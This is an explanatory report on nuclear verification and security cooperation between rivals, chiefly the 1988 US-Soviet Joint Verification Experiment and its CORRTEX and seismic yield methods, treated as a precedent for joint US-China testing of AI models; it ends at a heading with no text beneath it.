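# Nuclear security cooperation between rivals as a precedent for joint AI testing with China

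## What have nuclear rivals done together, and what is joint AI testing?

Nuclear security cooperation between rivals is work that competing nuclear powers do together to check, protect or study nuclear weapons and the materials inside them. The United States did such work with the Soviet Union in 1988, with Russia from 1992, and with China on and off from the late 1970s until the two countries opened a training center near Beijing in 2016. People who want Washington and Beijing to test AI systems together now cite this history. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues open *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) with the 1988 work as an example of rivals managing a dangerous technology. They also warn that testing AI models for chemical, biological or nuclear abilities could leak information to the partner.

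Much of the record of this cooperation comes from people who took part. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped start the programs with Russia and China and still thinks they were right. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the Chinese case. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in Monterey, keeps an online archive on the Soviet and Russian cases as a companion to a book Hecker edited on the laboratory work. These sources document well who went where and when, but their judgments about who benefited need to be checked against other evidence.

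### The three cases

A weapons laboratory is a state institute that designs nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore are American examples. Russia's are at Sarov and Snezhinsk, two formerly secret cities, and China's is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, whose main site is at Mianyang in Sichuan. Their staff know how the bombs work, so talking with them was useful but also risky.

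The Soviet case grew out of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified. The treaty prohibits underground nuclear tests that release more energy, or yield, than 150 kilotons. That equals 150,000 tons of TNT, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would keep to the limit anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they could not agree on how to measure each other's explosions. In 1987 weapons specialists joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two sides decided to resolve the dispute with an experiment. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the plan for one explosion in Nevada and one near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, with both countries measuring the yield on site.

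American and Soviet scientists worked at each other's test sites in August and September 1988, according to White House statements in the Reagan Library (1988). Each country gave the other access to a very secret site, and they shared measurements of two explosions. The White House said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX, a method that estimates yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a buried cable. Moscow favored the seismic method, which uses ground waves recorded at a distance. The treaty entered into force on December 11, 1990, according to the Arms Control Association.

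In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the Russian weapons laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos. Hecker and John Nuckolls, who ran Livermore, went to Sarov and Snezhinsk two weeks later. The Americans worried about the safety of weapons, plutonium and expertise in a state that could barely pay its scientists. The Russian laboratories were short of money and morale, and they found partners of equal experience in the Americans. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Doomed to Cooperate* dates the first joint experiment to September 1993, when scientists from Los Alamos and Sarov used an explosive magnetic generator that Sarov had designed.

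In a lab-to-lab program, weapons laboratories arrange this kind of cooperation directly with each other, with their governments' approval. In Russia it began with basic science, and the contacts made there made possible a larger effort in nuclear material protection, control and accounting, which means the guards, barriers, measurements and records that keep plutonium and enriched uranium from being stolen or lost. Only an accurate inventory will reveal that an employee has been stealing material, even where fences can stop outsiders.

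Cooperation with China has lasted longer and been less structured. A Chinese scientific delegation toured Los Alamos in July 1978, months before the two countries established full diplomatic relations. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in measuring and recording nuclear material, and by July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven. The American laboratories also had contact with China's weapons designers during this period. Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos in 1988, and Hecker went to Mianyang in October 1994.

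Washington hoped for better-guarded nuclear material, tighter export controls and China's signature on a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Chinese weapons scientists, according to Hecker, wanted partners in basic research and were curious about weapon safety. The State Department authorized a lab-to-lab program in July 1994 but limited it to nonproliferation and material security. Its main event was a demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material. Hecker and Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) both report that the program ended after a House committee issued the 1999 Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

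Work with China's civilian nuclear bodies later resumed. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence for nuclear security on the outskirts of Beijing. The United States was to provide equipment and expertise, according to Physics Today's *US—China nuclear cooperation* (2011). The Harvard physicist Hui Zhang (2016), who was otherwise enthusiastic about the project, wrote that by the time the Center opened, cooperation had advanced in every area "except the one that arguably matters most: the military sector." Official engagement has since stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2026), a Washington nonprofit, blames strategic competition. It now helps run a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments. The July 2026 round met at the Center, and its agenda included using AI to help guard nuclear sites.

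| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 3, 1974 | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty opens for signature | Arms Control Association |
| July 1978 | A Chinese scientific delegation visits Los Alamos | Hecker |
| December 1987 | Washington and Moscow agree to design a joint experiment | Reagan Library |
| August 17, 1988 | Both countries measure an explosion in Nevada | Reagan Library |
| September 1988 | Both countries measure an explosion near Semipalatinsk | Reagan Library |
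| December 11, 1990 | The treaty enters into force | Arms Control Association |
| February 1992 | American and Russian laboratory directors exchange visits | Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
| September 1993 | Los Alamos and Sarov run their first joint experiment | Center for Nonproliferation Studies |
| July 1994 | The State Department authorizes a laboratory program with China | Hecker |
| June 1998 | American and Chinese specialists demonstrate material security in Beijing | Hecker |
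| 1999 | The Cox Report appears and the laboratory program with China ends | Hecker |
| January 2011 | Washington and Beijing agree to build the Center of Excellence | Physics Today |
| March 18, 2016 | The Center opens | Zhang |
| July 28–29, 2026 | American and Chinese experts meet at the Center | NTI |

### Verification, assistance and scientific exchange

The word "cooperation" covers activities that carry quite different risks. Verification means checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Assistance means helping a rival secure its own nuclear material. Scientific exchange means doing research together or learning from each other's research.

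The 1988 experiment counts as verification, though strictly it was a rehearsal, because the two sides were trying out methods for a treaty not yet in force. A government that breaks a limit on testing will try to hide it, so verification needs a measurement that even a suspicious visitor can trust and that doesn't reveal how the weapon works. It also needs a limit to check against, which the Americans and Soviets already had in writing.

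Assistance is easier in one respect, because it can benefit the helper even without trust. When a Russian institute locked up its plutonium, Americans were safer whether or not anyone in Washington trusted Moscow. But the helper must be willing to part with something, and that willingness has varied. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. The devices were then simple enough to explain without compromising weapons information. Two decades later, Chinese specialists asked for help with the same technology through Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director. Hecker reports that Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

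Scientific exchange is the hardest of these activities to limit, because the two sides are exchanging knowledge itself. Hecker believes that Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons facts than about how American laboratories train people and organize research. He offers this to rebut the charge of large-scale theft, but it can also be read as a warning that visitors may learn what is most useful to them in meetings where nobody mentions a secret.

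The Russian program and the Chinese contacts both started as scientific exchange. The Russian program grew to include a great deal of assistance. Washington steered the official Chinese program toward assistance, with some joint work on verification technology. That was not what the Chinese weapons laboratory most wanted. Its former director, Hu Side, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on material security and related matters. The Center of Excellence is also assistance, and it went to the civilian sector. None of the Chinese programs gave either country a way to check the other's compliance with an arms agreement.

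For AI testing, the 1988 experiment is the most useful precedent for measuring something dangerous that a rival owns and will not fully reveal. The Russian and Chinese programs offer more evidence about long visits, working relationships and what happens to both when political relations worsen, but much less about how to detect cheating.

### What a test of an AI model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A tester does not need the weights, because the model can run on its developer's computers while the tester sends it tasks and records the answers.

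A low test score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester gave it a poor prompt, no tools or too little time. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training used to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Two teams that use different elicitation can get different results from the same model, so countries that want to compare results must agree on elicitation as well as the test questions.

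*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarizes current shared guidance for testing AI models. Under this guidance, evaluators first define what they want to learn and choose suitable benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They then control the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, refine how they draw out the model's abilities over several rounds, and keep logs that help them find errors.

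Government testers can also get access that the public lacks. Under May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the American testing center evaluates models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers want these versions because when a model refuses to plan a computer attack, they learn only that its safeguards held, not what it could do without them.

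In joint AI testing, bodies from two or more countries evaluate models for dangerous abilities or failures under an agreed procedure. One form is parallel testing, in which each country tests its own models by a shared procedure and exchanges only agreed results, so testers from both countries need not work on the same model. Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work jointly. Their example of collaboration is a testing exercise by the American and British institutes.

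### Who tests models

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that CAISI also has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from August 2024 and have since been renegotiated.

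The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, now also has a large part. An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for classified benchmarks that the agency administers and for voluntary government access to models before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration settled the details of tests that measure hacking ability in August. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unknown whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Either way, the NSA's role would matter to a Chinese partner because an intelligence service would be running part of the American testing system.

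In Britain, testing is done by AISI, while China divides the work among several bodies. Since 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In 2025, a group of Chinese universities and research institutes presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the institutes abroad. Outsiders cannot easily judge how thoroughly Chinese bodies test frontier models for abilities such as hacking.

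China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network produced the guidance on elicitation and scoring that AISI summarizes, so China took no part in that work. China has meanwhile set up its own organization, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it launched in July, with Russia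 among the founders.

### What a rival could learn

Counterintelligence exposure is what a rival's intelligence service could learn or copy, and whom it could recruit, through the cooperation. Both sides face it. When Agnew visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, in 1982, he picked up rock cores and gave them to colleagues at Los Alamos to analyze. Five Americans went there in 1990, and Hecker writes that three of them had links to foreign intelligence analysis. According to a 2026 history in the Foreign Service Journal, the magazine of the American diplomats' association AFSA, information from such trips about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

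An AI test would put other things at risk, including the model weights, the elicitation methods, the test questions and the loyalty of the people involved. Canada's institute advises evaluators to be open about their methods but to withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological or cyber threats and techniques for defeating safeguards. That advice concerns ordinary publication, and sharing with a rival's testing body is riskier.

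How well the nuclear cases can guide a joint AI test depends on what information leaked, which protections kept the important secrets safe, and whether verification and security practices lasted after relations worsened. It also depends on whether those findings apply to software, which, unlike a bomb in a test shaft, a thief can copy without taking the original.

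## How did the 1988 experiment measure nuclear explosions, and what did it find?

The Joint Verification Experiment grew out of a dispute over how accurately the United States could measure the size of Soviet nuclear tests. Seismic stations around the world pick up any explosion of 150 kilotons, so the United States could easily detect a large Soviet test, but it had trouble estimating the yield. In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that its seismic estimates of Soviet yields were uncertain by a factor of two, accused Moscow of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit, and asked to put American instruments next to Soviet explosions. Critics such as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, replied that better seismic estimates had been possible all along, and that officials who wanted to keep testing had a motive to ignore them.

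The technical record comes mostly from the critics. Gregory van der Vink had directed a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). The physicist Frederick Lamb supplied that study's analysis of CORRTEX and wrote the fullest public account of the technique, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988). Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a test ban. Agreement among these critics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and their claims are better supported where the weapons laboratories agreed with them.

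### What a factor of two means

A factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95 out of 100 estimates will fall between half the actual yield and twice that yield. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, that range is 75 to 300 kilotons, and more than half of the estimates will fall between 118 and 190 kilotons.

Robert Barker, who led the American side in formal talks on testing, told Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have a yield as high as 300, twice the legal limit. This made it sound as if the Soviet Union could use the uncertainty to cheat, but Lamb calculates that a 300-kiloton test has only one chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 or less, and that two such tests have one chance in 1,600 of both looking legal. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the same 300-kiloton test is just as likely to look like 600 kilotons or more. A government planning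 a series of tests above the limit would have to expect at least one to reveal the violation.

This reasoning holds only for random errors, which vary unpredictably from test to test. A systematic error pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over many tests does not remove it. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a country could exploit a large systematic error if it knew of the error and its rival did not. In this dispute, however, the main systematic error hurt Moscow by making Soviet tests look bigger than they were.

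### Why Soviet tests looked too big

The seismic method starts with the P wave, which is usually the first to reach a distant station. Analysts measure its height on the recording, correct for distance, and average the readings from many stations to get a magnitude. They then convert magnitude into yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

magnitude = constant + slope × log(yield) + bias correction

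The United States had fitted its formula to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Nevada is geologically young and active. The rock deep beneath it is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion there therefore produces a larger P wave than an equal explosion in Nevada, and an analyst who uses the Nevada formula without the bias correction will overestimate the Soviet explosion's yield.

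American scientists had known this since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, with an announced yield of 80 kilotons. The Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons from its P waves.

For Kazakhstan, the Office of Technology Assessment put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. The effect on the estimated yield depends on the slope of the formula. The official American slope was secret, but a typical value is about 0.8 units for each tenfold increase in yield. With that slope, ignoring a difference of 0.35 multiplies the estimate by about 2.7, so a legal 150-kiloton test looks like one of roughly 410 kilotons. Correcting for only half of the difference still gives an estimate of about 250 kilotons.

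Official US practice was once close to a half correction. When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the Air Force center that monitors foreign tests reported Soviet yields well above it. In 1977 the center's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended about half of what the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That caution makes sense for military planning but is a poor basis for accusing the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and van der Vink and Paine trace the charges of the 1980s to it. Washington raised the correction several times as evidence accumulated, but the charges continued.

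One of the accusers' arguments did not depend on any single estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* points out that the Soviet Union nearly doubled the size of its tests within a year after Washington cut its estimates of Soviet yields. The accusers inferred that Moscow had been testing up to the limit and was now exceeding it. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew after the treaty's first two years, but it offered other possible explanations, including a decision to move big tests there from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

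The overall distribution of tests supports the Soviet side of this argument. With a low bias correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. This is expected if both countries tested close to the limit, since about half of all estimates of a test at the limit will exceed it. Lawrence Livermore did its own statistical study and told the Senate in 1987 that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. That finding carries particular weight because it did not come from supporters of a test ban.

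### How far could seismic estimates improve?

The factor of two described an old way of working, in which analysts used only P waves from a site they had never calibrated. Other waves carry information too. Rayleigh waves travel along the earth's surface, and Lg waves travel through its upper crust, so both largely bypass the hot rock that weakens P waves under Nevada. If the random errors of several methods are independent, averaging the methods reduces the overall error. For methods that are equally good, the combined uncertainty factor F is

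F = exp(ln K / √Z)

where K is the uncertainty factor of each method and Z is the number of methods. With K = 2, one method gives 2.0, two give 1.6 and three give 1.5.

The methods differ in precision. At the Nevada site, the uncertainty factor was 1.45 for P waves alone, 1.74 for Lg waves, and 2.13 for a measure of the force acting at the source. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, combined the three methods in a weighted average and got a factor of 1.33. A standard calculation that gives more weight to the more precise methods produces the same number, which supports the assumption that the errors were independent.

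Averaging cannot remove the bias between two test sites. To correct for it, a country has to calibrate the foreign site by recording the waves from explosions there whose yields it knows. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after both sides had ratified it. The Senate hesitated to ratify because the yield estimates were poor, but they stayed poor partly because the exchange depended on ratification. The exchange also gave neither country a way to check the yields that the other reported. An on-site measurement could provide that check.

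### From a crushed cable to a yield

CORRTEX exploits the fact that a bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the surrounding rock. The measurement goes as follows:

1. Drillers sink a narrow satellite hole parallel to the shaft that holds the nuclear charge, about 10 meters away and slightly deeper. For a test near 150 kilotons the charge lies roughly 650 meters down.
2. Technicians lower an electrical cable into the satellite hole and survey its exact path.
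3. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse reflects from the far end, and its travel time gives the length of the cable.
4. When the charge explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it. Pulses now reflect from the crushed point, which moves upward as the shock spreads, so each pulse returns sooner than the one before.
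5. Analysts convert the shrinking length into the radius of the shock wave. If the cable runs straight down at a distance d from the charge, the radius R follows from Pythagoras: R² = d² + (L₀ − L)², where L₀ is the length at which the shock first crushes the cable and L is the length at a later moment.
6. They fit a curve to the radius as it grows with time, and the curve that fits best gives the yield.

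Lamb offers a simplified formula for the speed of the shock wave:

D = A[1 + (Rt/R)^(3/2)]

Here D is the speed of the shock front at distance R from the explosion, and A is the speed it approaches as it weakens. The transition radius, Rt, is roughly where the shock stops being driven mainly by the explosion and starts to travel at a speed set by the rock. It grows as the cube root of the yield, so an explosion with eight times the yield has twice the transition radius.

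In granite, A is 2.8 kilometers per second and Rt is 3.8 meters for a yield of 1 kiloton. For 150 kilotons, Rt is 3.8 × 5.31, or about 20.2 meters, so at a distance of 20 meters the shock front moves at 2.8 × (1 + 1.01), or about 5.6 kilometers per second. For 100 kilotons, Rt is 17.6 meters and the speed at the same distance is about 5.1 kilometers per second. The 50% larger yield makes the shock only about 10% faster. At 60 meters the speeds are 3.35 and 3.25 kilometers per second, a difference of just 3%, so the cable has to be close to the charge to distinguish the two yields.

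Real granite behaves less simply, because it changes its structure under pressure and because the shock eventually splits in two. For actual estimates the Reagan administration proposed a curve drawn from past tests, the Los Alamos Formula:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

with the radius R in meters, the time t in milliseconds and the yield W in kilotons. The curve works only during a brief interval in which the type of rock makes little difference to the radius. For 150 kilotons the interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds after the explosion, while the shock front travels from 11 to 24 meters. Physicists did not fully understand why the interval existed. They had found it in the rocks where the United States had tested, almost all of them in Nevada, and knew that some other rocks behave quite differently.

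The formula also makes the calculated yield sensitive to errors in distance, because the yield rises as nearly the sixth power of the radius at a given moment. At 17 meters, a 1-meter error changes the radius by 6% but the yield by about a third, or some 50 kilotons. The electronics could locate the crushed point to within about 5 centimeters. The larger risk was a poor survey of the holes or a cable that did not run straight inside its hole.

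### The Piledriver example

An analyst must also decide which part of the recording to use. Van der Vink and Paine report how this choice affects the estimates for Piledriver, an American explosion in granite with an announced yield of 62 kilotons. The data came from SLIFER, an earlier technique that also used a crushed cable, because every CORRTEX recording was still classified when Lamb and the Office of Technology Assessment wrote. If an analyst uses a window of 4.5 milliseconds and gives each data point equal weight, the individual estimates range from about 45 to 175 kilotons and average 110. A narrower window, chosen from experience with similar rock and yields, gives estimates from about 45 to 75 kilotons, with an average of 60.

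Analysts had a reason for using the narrow window, but its correct position depends on the yield, which is what they are trying to find. They therefore start with a guess, pick the matching window, calculate a new yield and repeat until the answer settles. The recording provides some help because, when the method's assumptions hold, successive estimates from it trace a U shape whose bottom lies near the true yield. Piledriver produced such a curve, but a small explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment common in Nevada, did not. For that explosion, the standard window gave an average of only about 60% of the true yield.

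Besides sharing the recordings, the two rivals needed to agree on which milliseconds to use and to know the rock well enough to defend the choice.

The arrangement of the test could also skew the measurement. The nuclear charge sits in a canister that can be 15 meters long, and if the charge is at one end, energy rushes toward the other and distorts the shock wave. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations in which this changes the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. An accurate measurement therefore required limits on the canister and foreign inspectors to examine its exterior, which brought them uncomfortably close to the weapon.

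### Which method was more accurate?

Administration officials called CORRTEX a direct measurement and the seismic method an indirect one. Lamb rejects the distinction. Both methods record how the ground moves and work backward to the yield, so errors about the rock affect both. The more useful comparison is between uncertainty factors:

| Method and conditions | Uncertainty factor | 95% range for a 150-kiloton test | Source |
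|---|---|---|---|
| P waves only, Soviet site not calibrated | 2 | 75–300 kilotons | Lamb |
| Several seismic methods, site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 | 94–240 kilotons (at 1.6) | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Several seismic methods, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons | Office of Technology Assessment |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet site, as the State Department predicted | 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons | Lamb |
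| CORRTEX in Nevada, as the State Department claimed | 1.15 | 130–173 kilotons | Lamb |

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in May 1988, three months before the first explosion, that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than a well-calibrated seismic method, though it had a modest advantage over an uncalibrated one. The office suggested using CORRTEX on a few explosions to calibrate the Soviet site and then relying on seismic stations, which would not require foreign teams at every test. But the administration wanted to use CORRTEX on every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, according to a Natural Resources Defense Council talk in the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*.

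Administration witnesses told a House committee that the study was flawed. According to van der Vink and Paine, the committee asked for technical evidence and received none. The administration's own figure for Soviet sites was based on four trials with a satellite hole, all in Nevada. It applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock where Americans had tested before. CORRTEX needs weeks of preparation beside a known shaft, so it could never reveal a secret test.

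### Preparing the two explosions

In January 1988 each country sent 20 specialists to the other's test site. Fred Huckabee, an American drilling expert, described the visit to the Soviet site 17 years later in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Fred Huckabee* (2007). It was 30 below zero, and the Soviet hosts gave their technical briefing in an army tent, with their charts clipped to a clothesline. Huckabee recalled that Soviet shafts were at most 36 inches wide, while American ones were up to 120. The satellite hole needed to be only 12¼ inches wide, but it had to be straight.

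The two governments signed the agreement for the experiment, which was 105 pages long with its annex, at the Moscow summit at the end of May. Each side could place sensing cables in both the main shaft and the satellite hole, and use recordings from five of its own distant seismic stations. On June 28 they also exchanged seismic data, geological information and yields for five earlier tests each, which let both sides begin calibration.

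Comparing two ways of measuring an explosion's yield is easier when the right answer is known from a third source. Moscow had originally suggested that each country supply the nuclear charge for the explosion at the other's site, so that the visitors could compare their measurements with a yield they knew from the design. Instead, each country exploded its own device, and the two sides agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the main shaft as the official yield for the experiment. That gave them a common reference number, but it came from one of the methods in dispute.

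Moving the equipment was a large operation. Photo captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* record a load of 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment. According to the *JVE Airlift Fact Sheet* (1988), one C-5 transport plane was due to leave Indian Springs, Nevada, on April 15 with about a dozen passengers, refuel in the air, stop in Delaware and Frankfurt, and reach Semipalatinsk two days later. Huckabee remembered five such flights, for which the Energy Department paid the Air Force about $1 million each. The drilling equipment came home by ship. The total of about $5 million for the flights is one participant's recollection, and it excludes the cost of the drilling, the staff and the nuclear devices.

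Huckabee also remembered a Soviet navigator boarding in Helsinki to guide the planes through Soviet airspace. He recalled that an American airman broke his ankle trying to stop a rolling steel drill collar with his foot, and that Soviet medics set it.

Several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the first explosion. Viktor Mikhailov led their technical delegation, which included specialists from the weapons laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies records that Mikhailov later called personal contact with American nuclear physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure, the main result of the experiment.

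### Results in Nevada

The United States exploded its device, code-named Kearsarge, on August 17, 1988. Soviet specialists recorded the shock wave with their own cables in both holes, and the two sides exchanged data in Geneva on August 30.

The Washington Post reported on September 8 that CORRTEX had measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The planned yield was about 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, and ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation.'" Lamb cites press reports that also put the American seismic estimate at about 140. The State Department said the test had stayed within the limit.

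If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the CORRTEX readings were 11% to 16% too high. That is well within the factor of 1.3 that Washington had predicted for Soviet sites, but at the edge of the 15% accuracy it claimed for Nevada. If the claimed accuracy was right, Lamb puts the chance of one reading above 150 kilotons and another above 160 at about one in 300. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the two cables recorded the same explosion in the same rock and may well have shared an error. Even so, the result embarrassed officials who had dismissed the seismic method as unreliable.

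It did not prove them wrong about Kazakhstan, because the seismic method was working under favorable conditions in Nevada. The Americans had built their seismic formula on that site, and the Soviet side had received yields for five earlier tests there only weeks before. The 140 kilotons was also a planned yield, and experimental devices often release somewhat more or less energy than their designers expect. Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris could have measured the actual yield to within about 10%. The Energy Department reportedly decided to do this analysis, but five years later van der Vink and Paine were still relying on the Washington Post's figures.

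### Results in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union exploded its device near Semipalatinsk on September 14. American teams used CORRTEX cables in both holes. They chose not to set up seismic instruments nearby, which Lamb attributes to Washington's strong preference for CORRTEX. The American government thus passed up a chance to compare the two methods at close range on Soviet soil.

Outside scientists could still estimate the yield from distant stations. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström used seismic waves to estimate it at 113 kilotons, close to the reported on-site values. This is better evidence about the dispute than the Nevada result, because the explosion took place in the rock that had caused the trouble. With the slope and bias used earlier, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula without correction would have estimated roughly 300 kilotons for the same explosion.

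One explosion cannot establish an uncertainty factor, but other data are consistent with the 1988 result. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests in Kazakhstan. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with estimates from Lg waves recorded in Norway, and all four estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Four is a small sample, and the yields were the Soviet government's own figures, but the seismic method performed about as well as the Office of Technology Assessment had predicted.

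The American government refused to release the most useful numbers, the yields of the Soviet explosion and of the five earlier Soviet tests, which would have let independent seismologists check the bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had given permission, but the chief American negotiator declared that the two sides had never agreed on release. The Natural Resources Defense Council, Paine's employer, was among the groups that sued for the data. The Energy Department argued in court that the evidence of Soviet consent was hearsay, and that it could not reveal what it knew of the Soviet position because that came from confidential talks. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

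## Did the 1988 experiment lead to lasting verification?

The 1988 experiment led to a verification agreement that still binds the United States and Russia, but only two measurements under it are on record, both of American explosions. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the agreement, a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in Washington on June 1, 1990. It lets each country measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons on site, with a method such as CORRTEX, and record them from seismic stations inside the testing country. Inspectors may also examine the site of any test above 35 kilotons.

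The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on September 25, 1990, and it entered into force that December. Despite the vote, there was disagreement about what should come next. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the Senate's resolution endorsed both continued testing and negotiations to end it. The Bush administration told the senators that it wanted to apply the protocol for an unspecified period before considering any further limits.

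### Two explosions measured under the treaty

The Soviet Union conducted its last announced nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under it. They nearly did in 1991, when the Soviet Union announced two tests at Semipalatinsk and the United States prepared to send inspectors. But Kazakhstan's president closed the site on August 29, and Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium on October 5. One nuclear device, already in place for a test, remained at Semipalatinsk after the Soviet Union broke up.

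Moscow did use its own right to monitor American tests. In late June 1991, 23 Soviet inspectors arrived in Nevada to watch the drilling for a test named Hoya. Most went home after a month, but five stayed until September 10, through the failed coup in Moscow that August. The explosion took place on September 14. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas* confirms that the inspectors were not present and had left their instruments to record it. They later returned to collect the data and sign the inspection report.

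The second test, Junction, took place on March 26, 1992. *Operation JULIN*, a short history of that year's American tests, identifies it as a treaty verification test. The Los Angeles Times' *Year's First Nuclear Test Scheduled* reported beforehand that 23 scientists and officials, now representing Russia rather than the Soviet Union, would monitor it. For both tests, the American government announced only that the yield was between 20 and 150 kilotons, so outsiders cannot use the tests to compare methods.

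| Explosion | Date | Place | Visitors who measured it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearsarge | August 17, 1988 | Nevada | Soviet | Joint Verification Experiment |
| Soviet explosion | September 14, 1988 | Near Semipalatinsk | American | Joint Verification Experiment |
| Hoya | September 14, 1991 | Nevada | Soviet | Treaty protocol |
| Junction | March 26, 1992 | Nevada | Russian | Treaty protocol |

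The United States conducted its last nuclear test on September 23, 1992. That month, Congress approved a moratorium on testing until July 1993 and an end to all testing after 1996, unless another country tested after then.

On-site measurement had little to do with any of these decisions. In February 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material, which drifted over a town near the Semipalatinsk site. On two days' notice, 5,000 people came to a protest in the Kazakh capital, and the movement that followed helped close the site. In the United States, Congress forced a reluctant president to halt testing. Once the large explosions stopped, the inspectors had nothing to measure. Joint AI testing is unlikely to end for that reason, because developers keep releasing new models.

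### Did the experiment break a deadlock?

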